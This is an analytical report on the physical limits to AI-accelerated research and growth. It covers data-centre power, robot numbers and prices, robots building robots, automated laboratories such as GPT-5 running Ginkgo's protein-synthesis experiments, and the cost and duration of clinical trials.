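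Connecting to the grid on flexible terms may be much cheaper than waiting for a standard connection. The grid operator connects the data centre sooner if it agrees to use less power when supply is short. Shutting down for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, would waste about $76 million in capital charges, a hundredth of the cost of an idle year. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects, but regulators would have to change their rules.

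Technology companies have signed agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, which manufacturers plan to build largely in factories. The first are not due until around 2030. Factory production could give these reactors a better learning rate than large nuclear plants, but only if companies build many of the same design.

### How far power limits computing

The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. More efficient chips get more computing out of each kilowatt-hour. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 and uses nearly five times as much power, so efficiency improved by about 50% a year. Together, these rates would allow computing power to grow about 1.9-fold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power grew faster than that in 2025, when it tripled.

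The IEA projects electricity use from expected server shipments, so its projection doesn't measure how much power utilities could supply, and a shortage of chips would lower it as much as a shortage of power. Spencer and Singh cite estimates that the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, roughly what the IEA expects companies to install. Easing the power shortage alone might therefore add little computing power before 2028. In the meantime, companies that own efficient chips can still improve their algorithms, which takes no electricity beyond what their experiments use.

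## Robots and automated factories

Laboratory robots can do the physical part of experiments in automated research, and industrial robots can help build the chip plants, power stations and laboratories that research needs. Industrial robots could eventually matter more, because they can also make more robots. But nobody has a reliable long-run series of robot prices, so it is much less certain how fast robots improve than how fast chips or solar panels do.

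### How many robots there are

Industrial robots are mostly programmable arms that weld, lift or assemble. Factories had 5 million of them in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association whose members include many robot makers. At 9% growth, the stock doubles every eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

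The 5 million figure is partly calculated. For every country except Japan, IFR adds up the installations of the last 12 years and assumes that older robots have stopped working (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021, *Tracking the Rise of Robots*). If robots last longer than 12 years, the true number is higher.

A single country can expand its robot stock much faster than the world as a whole. China's grew from 1 million to 2 million between 2021 and 2024, according to IFR data reported by China Daily (2025).

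Most of these robots work in places designed around them. According to Cette, Spiezia and Nobile's *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies*, about 45% of the 2021 stock was in factories that make cars and other transport equipment, and 30% was in electronics. These robots' record is weak evidence about robots on a building site, where the layout changes every day.

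### What a robot costs

IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that covers 2024, when factories installed 542,000 robots, the average price was about $31,000. But Jurkat and colleagues report that the robot is only about a third of the cost of a working system, which also needs computers, software and other equipment. IFR's figures for 2010, quoted in *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015), give the same share, with robots making up $5.7 billion of the $17.5 billion for complete systems. Halving the robot's price would therefore make the system only about a sixth cheaper. AI that programs robots might reduce the total cost more than cheaper arms would.

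*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) has the best-known price history. In its IFR data for six rich economies, robot prices roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, and fell by almost 80% after adjusting for quality. Adjusted for US inflation, those are falls of about 7% and 13% a year. The 7% rate is close to the median for Farmer and Lafond's technologies, and the 13% rate would rank sixth on their list, behind only the five information technologies.

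The data behind these rates are limited. Jurkat and colleagues describe how IFR built the index from the list prices of two models from each of five manufacturers. To adjust for quality, IFR treated a fifth of each robot as a computer and applied the US price index for computers to it. For the moving parts, it assumed that cost rises in proportion to improvements in payload, accuracy, speed and reach. Some of the measured fall therefore comes from falling computer prices, and the index leaves out discounts from the list price.

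Cette and colleagues report that the same method gives a yearly fall in robot prices of 11.1% for the United States and 28.6% for Japan. Over 15 years, robots would become about six times cheaper at the first rate and more than 150 times cheaper at the second. The Japanese figure is hard to believe for machines made largely of motors and metal.

IFR stopped compiling the index after 2005 because it took too much work and raised confidentiality problems. Since then, researchers have had to divide total sales by the number of robots sold. That average falls when buyers choose smaller robots, as many have, even if no model gets cheaper. For China, now the largest market, even the sales total was an IFR estimate when Jurkat and colleagues wrote. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) still relied on estimates by one of its own authors for the relative prices of different types of robot.

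Japan has better records, including a survey of manufacturers that gives robot sales and units for each kind of task from 1978 to 2017. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses this survey and shows that welding robots became steadily cheaper, while the price of assembly robots fell less. A forecast for robots in general should allow for such differences, since building a laboratory or a chip plant involves many kinds of task.

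### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots could work in places built for people, but most figures about them come from sellers or investors. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, advertised starting prices of $16,000 for its G1 in 2024 and $5,900 for the smaller R1 in 2025. Both are small and cannot replace a factory worker.

Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that a humanoid robot cost $30,000 to $150,000 to make, 40% less than its estimate a year earlier. Both estimates are rough ranges, so the drop is weak evidence of a trend.

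Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and the market research firm Omdia estimates that all manufacturers together shipped about 13,000. That total is about 2% of the number of industrial robots factories installed.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines how fast the physical economy could grow once machines can do all the work of making more machines. It describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things atom by atom or nearly so.

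In the second stage, growth depends on how long the stock of robots takes to double. Forethought estimates that the most recent doubling took six years, close to IFR's newer figures, but expects the first doubling under full automation to take about a year. Both of its methods for estimating the one-year figure assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

**Factories that make factories.** US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If they made only buildings and machines, they would need about two years to double that stock. Forethought raises this figure because complex factories can take more than a year to build and the calculation leaves out labour, which is roughly half the cost of making such equipment. It then lowers the figure because automated factories could run day and night, and better management by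 AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Forethought's final estimate of the doubling time is a year or less.

A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a humanoid robot would do the work of six people, because it would work three shifts a day and be twice as productive as the average worker. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months.

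But the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, whose owner might spread its cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories must double too, and the cost of each factory has to be recovered in one year. That makes the factory's part of the cost ten times as large. Building a factory in weeks would also cost much more than building it in a year or two. Forethought thinks that these problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, and that removing the cost of human thinking could halve that doubling time. It puts less weight on this method than on the first.

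(Anyone checking the note should know that its summary table prints both formulas upside down, and that it gives the manufacturing figures in billions. The worked steps use the right formulas.)

### Checking the one-year estimate

The first method assumes that everything the factories make goes into new factories. If owners reinvested only a fifth of the output, a doubling that takes two years would take ten.

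It also counts only manufacturers' own capital. Factories buy electricity and metals from power companies and mines, which need much more equipment for each dollar of output. If half the value of a new factory came from suppliers with $4 of capital per dollar of yearly output, the two years would become three. On the other hand, if each new machine immediately started producing more machines, compounding would shorten the two years to about 1.4.

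Forethought's second method is very sensitive to how much work a robot does. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robots learning assembly-type tasks, estimates that one arm running for 24 hours does about 75% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift, and that two arms do 150% to 200%. A $100,000 humanoid that matched the two arms would earn $60,000 to $80,000 a year and pay for itself in 15 to 20 months, instead of the five months Forethought gets by assuming sixfold productivity. This doesn't refute Forethought's figure, which is for robots directed by far better AI than today's.

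Wages are also a problem, because a robot can bring in as much as a worker is paid only while workers are scarce, and millions of robots would push that pay down.

Forethought's main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

### How quickly growth would accelerate

If robots become cheaper as factories make more of them, each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought has no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so it collects figures from other sectors. The learning rates in the table below are converted from these figures.

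| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 50% to 7% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 50% to 24% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 29% to 7% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 29% to 13% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Bloom and colleagues |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% | Bloom and colleagues |
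| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 29% to 7% | Bloom and colleagues |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | ARK Invest |

Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before their cost halves and their growth rate doubles.

The model's results depend heavily on which value in that range is used. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If cost halves with every doubling, the next doublings take six months, three months and so on, and growth in the model becomes infinite after two years. If halving the cost takes three doublings, growth becomes infinite after nearly five years, and if it takes five, after nearly eight. If it takes ten, the slow end for chemicals, energy and agriculture, growth becomes infinite after 15 years.

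Physical limits would constrain growth first. Forethought bases its view of the fastest possible growth on biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. It also estimates that sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, which leaves room for around 30 doublings of the robot population.

The entry for robots is the weakest in the table. ARK Invest, which runs funds that buy shares in robotics companies, published the figure without its raw data. The 50% learning rate is also above the usual range of 5% to 40%.

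The entries from Bloom and colleagues count doublings of research effort, while the others count doublings of units produced. Forethought acknowledges this in a footnote and assumes that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots does. The difference is large for Moore's law. The cost of transistors fell 44% with each doubling of cumulative production, so halving it took about 1.2 doublings of production, compared with 0.2 doublings of research effort.

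The price history of robots seems at first to support ARK's figure. In the 17 countries that Graetz and Michaels studied, the number of robots per hour worked rose about 2.5-fold between 1993 and 2007, or 1.3 doublings. Over roughly the same period, the real price of robots fell by about two thirds before adjusting for quality, or 1.6 halvings. Each halving of the price therefore took less than one doubling of robots per hour worked, as it would with a learning rate above 50%.

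As with milk's learning rate of 83%, much of the improvement probably did not come from making more units. Robot makers benefited from cheaper computers, and Adachi and colleagues mention the switch from hydraulics to electric motors. If other industries caused much of the fall in price, a boom in robot production would lower prices less than the learning rate suggests. Whether more capable AI could raise the learning rate is a separate question.

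Even if the number of humanoid robots doubles quickly, it starts small. Forethought counts fewer than 100,000 ever made by May 2025. If that number doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to reach 10 million, slightly more than the US construction workforce. If the initial one-year doubling time instead fell in proportion to cost, and cost halved every three doublings, it would take just under four years. Forethought expects manufacturers to convert existing car factories, which could shorten the early years. But robots also need chips, motors and metals, and Forethought warns that any kind of equipment with a slower experience curve and no substitute could hold back the rest.

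## Laboratory equipment and automated experiments

Biology laboratories use some of the fastest-improving equipment ever measured, but they also rely on staff, animals and growing cells that have hardly changed. Robots can do much of the manual work, and AI models have begun to choose experiments. How much research speeds up depends on which of these inputs an experiment needs.

### Reading DNA

From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds. The table uses figures from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

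| Period | Cost of a human-sized genome | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 82% |
| October 2011 to October 2015 | $7,743 to $1,245 | 37% |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 to $562 | 11% |

The sharp break began in January 2008, when, according to NHGRI, the centres switched to a new generation of machines that read millions of short fragments at once. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so the institute assumes that the new machines must read each position 30 times, compared with six for the old ones. The cost per letter of DNA fell about 4,400-fold in those four years, rather than 920-fold.

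Most of the fall in sequencing costs between 2011 and 2015 happened in a single quarter, when a new system from Illumina, the dominant maker of sequencing machines, cut the cost from $4,211 to $1,363. In a 2014 comment that SynBioBeta reproduces, the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson blamed the preceding plateau on a lack of competition, arguing that Illumina was effectively setting prices for the whole industry and had little reason to lower them.

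The improvement rate therefore depends a lot on the years chosen. It is 58% a year if the series stops in January 2013, almost the same as the 57% on Farmer and Lafond's list, but 44% over the full series. The last few figures are weak evidence because the centres had almost stopped sequencing. In each of the final two quarters, they sequenced only enough DNA for about 23 human genomes, compared with 18,000 in one quarter of 2019. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that the series ignores inflation, so real costs fell slightly faster.

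Cheaper sequencing shrank the sequencing budget only slightly. NHGRI gave its centres $124 million in 2007 and $110 million in 2011, and they read almost 3,500 times as much DNA in the quarter to October 2011 as in the same quarter of 2007. Scientists found uses for all of it. But NHGRI's figures leave out most of the work of analysing the results, such as identifying and interpreting variants, and that work grows with the amount of data. AI can probably help more with the analysis than with the sequencing itself.

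### Writing DNA

The price of making DNA to order has fallen more slowly than the price of reading it. According to Carlson (2022), gene-length DNA cost $4 a letter in 2003 and 2 cents in 2017, a fall of 32% a year. The price of the short strands from which suppliers assemble genes fell from 15 cents to 5 cents a letter, or 8% a year. The price of reading a genome fell 53% a year over the same period.

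List prices since then suggest that the decline has stalled. Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, charged 7 to 9 cents a letter in 2020, according to the prospectus in CapEdge's *Synthetic biology products*. Its competitor Elegen had a starting price of 15 cents in 2025 (*ENFINIA DNA 2025 Pricing Update*) and announced a cut to 7 cents in January 2026 (Elegen, 2026), which only matched what Twist had charged six years earlier. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* puts the median advertised price of four suppliers at 11 cents.

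Twist's genes in 2020 had at most 1,800 letters, while Elegen sells pieces several times longer, so the price doesn't reflect all of the improvement. Carlson warns that suppliers have often sold DNA below cost, and that many went bankrupt or were absorbed by other companies. Prices can rise when the surviving suppliers stop selling at a loss.

### Staff, animals and reagents

The US National Institutes of Health publishes a price index for what its research money buys, including wages and supplies. In most years the index has risen faster than prices in general, as Baumol's model predicts for an activity that depends on people.

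Machines can reduce the staff time needed for each result, even if staff cost just as much per hour. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* describes a sequencer that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of hands-on work to start a run. Animal work has no equivalent, because somebody has to feed and examine each mouse, and a mouse takes about ten weeks from conception to breeding age however much the laboratory spends.

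Some reagents are ordinary chemicals whose prices hardly change, while others are complicated biological mixtures that could be improved. The best-documented experiment by an AI-run laboratory was an attempt to make one of these mixtures cheaper.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the results guide the next choice. Older systems mostly use Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that predicts the result of each untried experiment and how uncertain that prediction is. Newer ones add a language model, which can read papers and operate the laboratory's software. Reliability matters more in these systems because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

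OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of burst bacteria (lysate) instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with four steps:

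1. GPT-5 designs a plate of 78 recipes, each repeated in four small wells.
2. Software checks that the robots can carry out the design with the reagents and volumes available.
3. Robots dispense the liquids, keep the plate warm, usually for 20 hours, and measure how much of a fluorescent test protein each well has made.
4. The results return to GPT-5, which analyses them, writes a notebook entry and designs the next plates.

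The laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the plates had serious design flaws.

### What GPT-5 contributed

About half of the saving came from the higher yield and half from a cheaper mixture. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and Ginkgo's standard reaction used less of both (25% lysate instead of 30%, and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7). GPT-5 did not choose these amounts, which were part of the set-up. The reductions account for roughly four fifths of the fall in cost per litre, although GPT-5's recipes still had to produce more protein from less material.

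The largest jump came in the fourth round, when Ginkgo's staff had improved the lysate and the DNA, and GPT-5 had gained internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier record. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. It also had no comparison group, such as human experts or ordinary Bayesian optimisation with the same robots. Smith and colleagues took the earlier recipe's yield from the published paper instead of measuring it again.

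People still prepared and loaded the reagents and wrote all the robots' instructions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein in one system. When the team tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### Fewer experiments

Choosing experiments better can also reduce the number needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compiled 63 comparisons from 42 studies. The typical self-driving system needed a sixth as many experiments as its comparison method to reach the same result. But the comparison method was most often random choice, which few chemists would use, and most of the studies replayed old data instead of running new experiments.

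In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, September 2026), a language model supervised Bayesian optimisation on a robotic platform for five days and raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. The campaign that people directed took 50 experiments. This saving of about half is probably a better guide than a factor of six, though it comes from a single reaction.

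Möller and colleagues also cite less encouraging results. In a search for catalysts, human experts spent 34.7 hours thinking about 160 experiments, compared with about one hour for a language model, but they found a better catalyst than the model did in either of its two attempts. In another study, AI agents did about as well when the real measurements were replaced with shuffled ones, apparently because they were relying on what they knew from training instead of learning from the results. If that is common, the last step of the loop adds little unless a statistical method uses the data.

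### The cost of an experiment

No published series appears to track the cost per experiment in automated or remotely operated laboratories. Such a series would need to record the cost of the same test every year, including equipment, staff and time lost to breakdowns, much as NHGRI did for sequencing. The title of Sisson's (2026) report on round-the-clock laboratories, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that breakdowns are still common.

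Möller and colleagues report the costs of an AI-run and a human-run campaign of experiments. Materials cost €4.26 per experiment in the AI campaign and €4.59 in the human one. The cost of running the language model raised the AI's total to €8.81 per experiment, compared with €4.65 for the human campaign. The AI campaign was still about 13% cheaper overall, at €203 against €233, because it ran fewer experiments. The human total includes only 6 cents per experiment beyond materials, so it evidently excludes the chemists' pay, and including that would favour the AI.

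The language model made up more than half of the AI campaign's cost, and its price is falling faster than that of any other part. If the model became ten times cheaper, an experiment would cost €4.72 and the campaign about €108. Making the model free would save only about €10 more on the campaign. Further savings would have to come from using fewer or cheaper materials.

### What robots can and cannot speed up

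Robots can shorten preparation, handle many samples in parallel and run all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person works. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports an automated system that made up to 6,048 thin films a day, and estimates that a chemist rarely completes more than about ten organic reactions a day. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the thin-film system shows how much parallel work can produce when each sample is simple.

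Doing more work in parallel does not shorten steps that must happen one after another. A thousand human cells that divide once a day need about ten days to become a million, whether a robot is tending 500 flasks of them or a student is tending one. If each round of experiments depends on the results of the last, these waits add up. The table shows the minimum time for six rounds, the number in the protein experiment.

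| What each round waits for | One round | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A cell-free reaction | 20 hours | 5 days |
| Human cells growing from a thousand to a million | 10 days | 2 months |
| One generation of mice | 10 weeks | 14 months |

Laboratories can sometimes avoid waiting for cells to grow by starting with more cells from a frozen stock, or run more variants at once so that they need fewer rounds. Ginkgo grew its bacteria in advance, froze the lysate and thawed it when needed, so no living cells had to grow during the reaction. This made the protein experiment an unusually good case for automation, but it still took six months. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, for a reaction that lasts 20 hours. Nearly all of that time went on steps that better software, more machines or faster supplies could shorten.

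### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, predicted that the physical parts of research would probably advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. It expected rapid growth in software, mathematics and early-stage molecular biology, with less certainty about experimental fields, where the pace depends on regulation and other social choices.

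The digital part of the forecast was too cautious. Epoch AI listed proving a substantial new theorem without human help among the tasks on which AI had shown little progress, and expected AI to help mathematicians turn proof sketches into computer-checked form by 2030. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had found, with a mathematician guiding the approach at first.

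The laboratory results are far more modest than the progress in proofs. The protein experiment lowered the cost of one test protein by 40%, and the chemistry campaign halved the number of experiments needed for one reaction. Progress in proofs and in experiments has no common unit, so nobody can say how far ahead digital research is. But it is ahead, as Epoch AI forecast, and the gap opened sooner than expected.

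The gap may narrow. Epoch AI also expected that cheap digital research would give companies strong reasons to remove physical bottlenecks, but left the effect of those efforts out of its forecast. Ginkgo is already replacing laboratory benches with robots (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*). Such investment could considerably shorten the 20-day rounds of a cell-free experiment, but it would save much less time in a study that has to wait for mice.

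## Clinical trials

Clinical trials test whether a drug that has passed laboratory and animal tests is safe and effective in people. They are the clearest case of an input whose cost rose for decades. They limit progress in medicine, but AI research doesn't depend on them, so slow trials can't hold back an intelligence explosion, though they can delay the treatments people hope it would bring.

### Eroom's law

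Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, counted the new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) per billion dollars that companies spent on research, adjusted for inflation. From 1950 the number halved about every nine years, so the cost of each drug rose by about 8% a year. They called this Eroom's law ("Moore" spelt backwards). According to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a dollar of research produced about a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950. Over the same period, DNA sequencing and computational chemistry became far cheaper.

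The 2012 paper proposed four causes, which Lubroth summarises in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. The first, "better than the Beatles", is that a new drug has to compete with every good old one. Most old drugs are now cheap generics, which make up over 90% of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. This competition pushes companies towards diseases that are harder to treat. It also makes trials larger, because a new drug's advantage over good existing treatment is small, and detecting an advantage half as large takes about four times as many patients.

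The second cause is the "cautious regulator". The thalidomide disaster led to a stricter US law in 1962, and regulators have tightened their requirements after later scandals but rarely loosened them. Scannell now thinks the label puts too much blame on regulators, because regulators reflect what society expects. In the 1950s, doctors experimented on patients in ways that few people would accept today.

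The third cause is a habit of responding to problems by adding money and staff. The fourth is too much faith in brute force, such as screening huge libraries of molecules. About 90% of drug projects fail in people, and most of those drugs presumably worked in animals and cells first. In Lubroth's interview, Scannell argues that a slightly more accurate laboratory model of a disease can help more than testing a hundred times as many molecules. He says AI trained on data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

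The decline in new drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. The FDA had been approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and that number has since roughly doubled. It approved 55 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *Cost to bring a drug to market*. Part of the recovery came from drugs for rare diseases, each of which helps fewer patients. Scannell's essay describes a modest improvement in drugs per dollar, but Scannell calls the trend flat in the more recent interview.

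The average cost of developing a new drug at the largest companies, including failures, rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*. Inflation explains about half of that increase, which leaves a real rise of nearly 3% a year. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* attributes part of the latest jump, from $2.23 billion in 2024, to a 4.6% fall in the number of drugs in late-stage development, which spreads spending over fewer drugs.

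### What a patient costs

*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) compares the research spending of 268 drug companies with the number of months patients spent in their trials. Each additional patient-month was associated with about $6,475 more in spending. At that rate, following 500 patients for a year costs about $39 million. That estimate includes laboratory work and overheads, so the trial alone would cost less.

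After inflation, the cost of a patient-month hardly changed between 2014 and 2019. Six years is a short record, but it supports treating trials as a service that doesn't get cheaper. Any rise in the cost of developing a drug over those years came from more patient-months or more failures.

Drug development and trial costs vary widely around their averages. Mulcahy and colleagues estimate a median cost of $708 million per new drug and a mean of $1.31 billion, but leaving out two of the 38 drugs lowers the mean by a quarter. AJMC's *More than 100-fold cost differences found for pivotal trials* reports medians of $41,117 per patient and $3,562 per visit for an older set of trials that led to approvals. The cheapest trial cost $2.1 million for four patients, and the most expensive cost $347 million.

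In cancer trials, drugs can be the main expense. At one Spanish hospital, they accounted for 92% of the cost, which came to about €71,000 per patient in phase III (*Financial impact of participating in oncology clinical trials*). Cheaper cognitive labor would do little to reduce this cost.

### Where the time goes

The median time from a drug's first test in people to its approval was 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024 and matching the 2022 peak, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The table divides a trial into steps. The times for analysis and follow-up are rough ranges, and the others come from the sources discussed below or from the FDA's standard timetable.

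| Step | Typical time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up hospitals | 5 months or more at 55% of sites | Contracts, ethics approval, training |
| Recruiting patients | 16 months | Finding eligible people who agree |
| Dosing and follow-up | Weeks to years | The body |
| Analysis | Weeks to months | Checking data, writing reports |
| FDA review | 8 to 12 months | Reading, questions and answers |

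AI can shorten most of the set-up, analysis and review, because they are mostly paperwork. The set-up figure comes from a December 2025 survey of trial sites by ICON, a company that runs trials for drug makers. In the same survey, 39% of sites said their timelines had worsened over two years, according to IntuitionLabs' *Clinical Trial Delays*.

Software can speed up recruitment by searching medical records for eligible patients, but it can't create more of them, and nurses still have to explain the trial to each one. The median recruitment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) shows that recruitment for cancer trials got faster, but these trials still recruit more slowly than others and made up a larger share of the total. The median can therefore rise even when recruitment is getting faster within each type of trial.

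If a drug went through three trials, each with five months of set-up and 16 months of recruitment, those two steps would take more than five of the ten years. That estimate is probably too high, since phase I trials are small and doctors treat the first patients while still recruiting others. But it suggests that much of the decade is not spent waiting for the drug to work. Companies also lose time between trials while they decide whether to continue and then prepare the next one. Those gaps grew by three months in 2025.

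Follow-up takes serial time, because doctors testing whether a cancer drug delays relapse have to wait for tumours to grow back, and better software doesn't speed that up. But enrolling more patients can shorten the wait. Suppose half of all patients relapse within 12 months, at a steady rate, and the trial needs 300 relapses to give a clear answer. With 400 patients, three quarters of them have to relapse, which takes 24 months, while with 1,200 patients only a quarter have to, which takes about five months.

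Both versions involve about 5,200 patient-months of treatment before relapse, so the faster one doesn't have to cost much more. But it needs three times as many patients, and recruiting them could take longer than the 19 months saved. A short trial can also miss side effects and benefits that appear late. Doctors can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, but it doesn't always predict whether patients live longer.

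### COVID-19 vaccines and RECOVERY

Two COVID-19 vaccines show how fast clinical trials can go. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing theirs in people on 23 April 2020 and started a combined phase II and III trial on 27 July. By 14 November, 152 sites had enrolled 43,548 people, or about 400 a day. The companies applied to the FDA for emergency authorisation on 20 November and received it on 11 December, less than eight months after the first tests in people. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine a week later. It did not fully approve the Pfizer vaccine until August 2021.

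Money let companies overlap steps they normally take one at a time. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if its Covid-19 vaccine succeeded, and it paid other companies for trials and factories before anyone knew the results. Pfizer and BioNTech started the large trial while still following the volunteers from the first trial. The FDA then reviewed the application in three weeks.

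Most of the large trial was serial time. Participants received two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of follow-up after the second. These waits took up about 12 of the 17 weeks between the trial's start and the application, so faster paperwork could have saved only a few more weeks.

The epidemic also sped up the trial. The main result was based on 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as long, or ten times as many people, to collect as many cases.

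RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, was faster to set up and much simpler. Its organisers at Oxford drafted the plan on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later. Doctors used a short consent form, a website assigned each patient to a treatment at random, and staff filled in a single follow-up form when the patient died, left hospital or reached 28 days. Much of the remaining data came from national health records.

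On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, the organisers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those who were not. By then more than 11,500 patients at over 175 hospitals had joined the trial, which was also testing several other drugs. The initial grant was £2.1 million, or about £180 a patient. That excludes the time of health-service staff, who did most of the work, so the full cost was higher, but probably still far below the tens of thousands of dollars per patient that trials usually cost.

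Neither case is typical. Vaccine developers could build on years of work on related coronaviruses, and RECOVERY tested existing drugs whose side effects doctors already knew. Both studied a common disease whose outcomes appear within weeks. RECOVERY's nine-day set-up is most likely to be repeated in other trials, since it depended mainly on approvals and organisation.

### Drugs designed with AI

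AI could also shorten development by sending better drugs into trials, so that fewer fail. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) reports that molecules from companies built around AI had a success rate of 80% to 90% in phase I. In phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works, the rate was about 40%, about the same as for other drugs. The analysis, by the Boston Consulting Group, covers only about two dozen molecules, according to ProMarket.

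The phase I result looks more impressive against some baselines than others. ProMarket puts the historical success rate at about half, while the FDA says that about 70% of drugs move on to phase II. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between small companies that use AI and similar companies that don't. The AI-enabled programmes had a phase I success rate of 75%, well above their peers, and a similar rate to them in phase II. Too few have finished phase III to compare.

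In the 2010 cost model from Eli Lilly, 54% of drugs pass phase I. Raising that to 85% would lower the direct cost of an approved drug by only about 17%, from $873 million to $724 million. Doubling the phase II success rate would save twice as much.

AI has helped more in phase I, plausibly because most of the programmes that Roland examined used it to design a molecule for a known biological target. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to reach its target, but it still fails in phase II if the target has little to do with the disease.

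Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. In a phase II trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. The groups were small, so a larger trial could easily give a different result. Other candidates have failed, including SGR-2921, whose trial Schrödinger stopped in August 2025 after the treatment was linked to two deaths, as IntuitionLabs reports.

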